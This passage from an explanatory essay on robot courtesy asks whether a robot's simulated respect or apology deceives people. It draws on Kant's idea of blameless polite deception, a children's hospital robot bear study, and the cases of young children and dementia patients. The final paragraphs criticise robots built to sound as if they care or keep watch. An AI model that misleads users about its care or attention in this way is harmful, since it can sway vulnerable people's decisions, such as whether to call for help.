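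They nevertheless think a machine that only simulates respect could do people good. They draw on research that defines being respected as feeling respected, whatever the other party's attitude. Feeling respected can improve people's health, motivation and performance, so a robot that simulates respect well enough to produce that feeling might bring the same benefits.

Whether this defends the simulation depends on why the person feels respected. Suppose Amira feels respected because she thinks the robot cares about her conversation. If the objection is right, the benefit depends on a false belief, and whoever encourages that belief is deceiving her for her own good. If she knows the robot doesn't care and is pleased anyway, nobody has deceived her, but she may only be enjoying not being interrupted. To separate these cases, researchers would have to compare users who know how the robot works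 with users who don't. The students who cried at *Steel Magnolias* suggest that a feeling can survive the knowledge that its object isn't real, but pity for a film character may survive that knowledge better than the sense that someone respects you.

An experiment in a children's hospital shows how hard it can be to tell what produces the benefit. Children aged three to ten chatted, sang and played games with a robot bear called Huggable. Those who met the moving robot, in person or on a screen, expressed more joy and less sadness than those who met the same robot without animation. But a specialist in the care of hospitalised children controlled the bear. The children may have been cheered up partly by a person's real attention, which an automatic bear would not have given them.

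Bellon and colleagues have their own reservation about these benefits. A robot's ability to avoid interrupting a coffee break is a benefit only if someone has decided to send robots there. The same is true in the office, where the robot's detour spares Amira and Jonas an interruption that they would not have risked without a robot crossing the room.

### Kant's blameless deception

Bellon and colleagues also draw on Immanuel Kant's view of politeness. When a host tells a dull guest that he is delighted to see him, Kant considered the deception blameless because the practice is open and familiar. The guest knows that hosts say this to everyone, so he forms no false belief. In *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant also says that people who act out virtues for long enough may come to have them.

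A robot's "I'm sorry" might be blameless for the same reason. If everybody knows that robots say this without feeling remorse, the words smooth things over and mislead no one. If the objection is right, Kant's remark about acquiring virtues doesn't apply to the robot, since repeating the apology would never make it sorry. The remark could still apply to Amira, who keeps up her own good manners by thanking the machine.

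The defence depends on everybody knowing that they are dealing with a machine, so it fails for someone who doesn't realise this, for example on the telephone or in a chat window. She interprets the apology by the conventions for people and therefore expects that somebody may be at least a little sorry. A company can fix this by telling her. Bellon and colleagues describe the opposite concealment, in which services present themselves as purely automatic while people in insecure jobs do some of the work unseen. Customers may then write rude messages to what they take for a program, and a person has to read them.

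It is harder to say what happens when users know that they face a machine but not what this implies. The dull guest discounts the host's delight, but he can still rely on the host, who would probably help if he fell ill and can be held to an invitation. He may not be able to rely on a robot in these ways, and he can't tell this from the words "delighted to see you". A convention works only if people share it, and the participants in Mathur and colleagues' survey disagreed even about whether AI agents have intentions. Eight per cent of them raised the concern that users might overestimate how much an agent understands socially. For now, then, Kant's defence covers people who know roughly how much a robot's courtesies mean, and designers can't assume that every user does.

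Young children are a clear exception. According to Clark and Fischer, children recognise by the age of four that films represent fictional worlds, but they don't distinguish between such worlds as adults do until they are at least seven. What they understand about robots at each age is still an open question. Telling a three-year-old that the bear is a machine would not teach her the convention that makes its show of affection blameless. The same may be true of a patient with advanced dementia, who might soon forget the explanation. In such cases the people responsible for the user can't defend the robot by appealing to what the user knows. They would have to argue that the comfort is worth the deception, as some carers do when they play along with a patient who thinks her dead husband is still alive.

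Well-informed adults can also become so absorbed that they stop thinking about what the robot is. This isn't deception if they can recall it when it matters, as Beth did between her toast and her remark in Danish. Suppose a hospital robot tells a patient at night, "I'll look after you," and she then has to decide whether to ring for a nurse about the pain in her chest. She knows the robot is a machine, but if its makers designed it to keep her absorbed and to sound as if it were keeping watch, they aren't excused because somebody explained to her earlier how it works.
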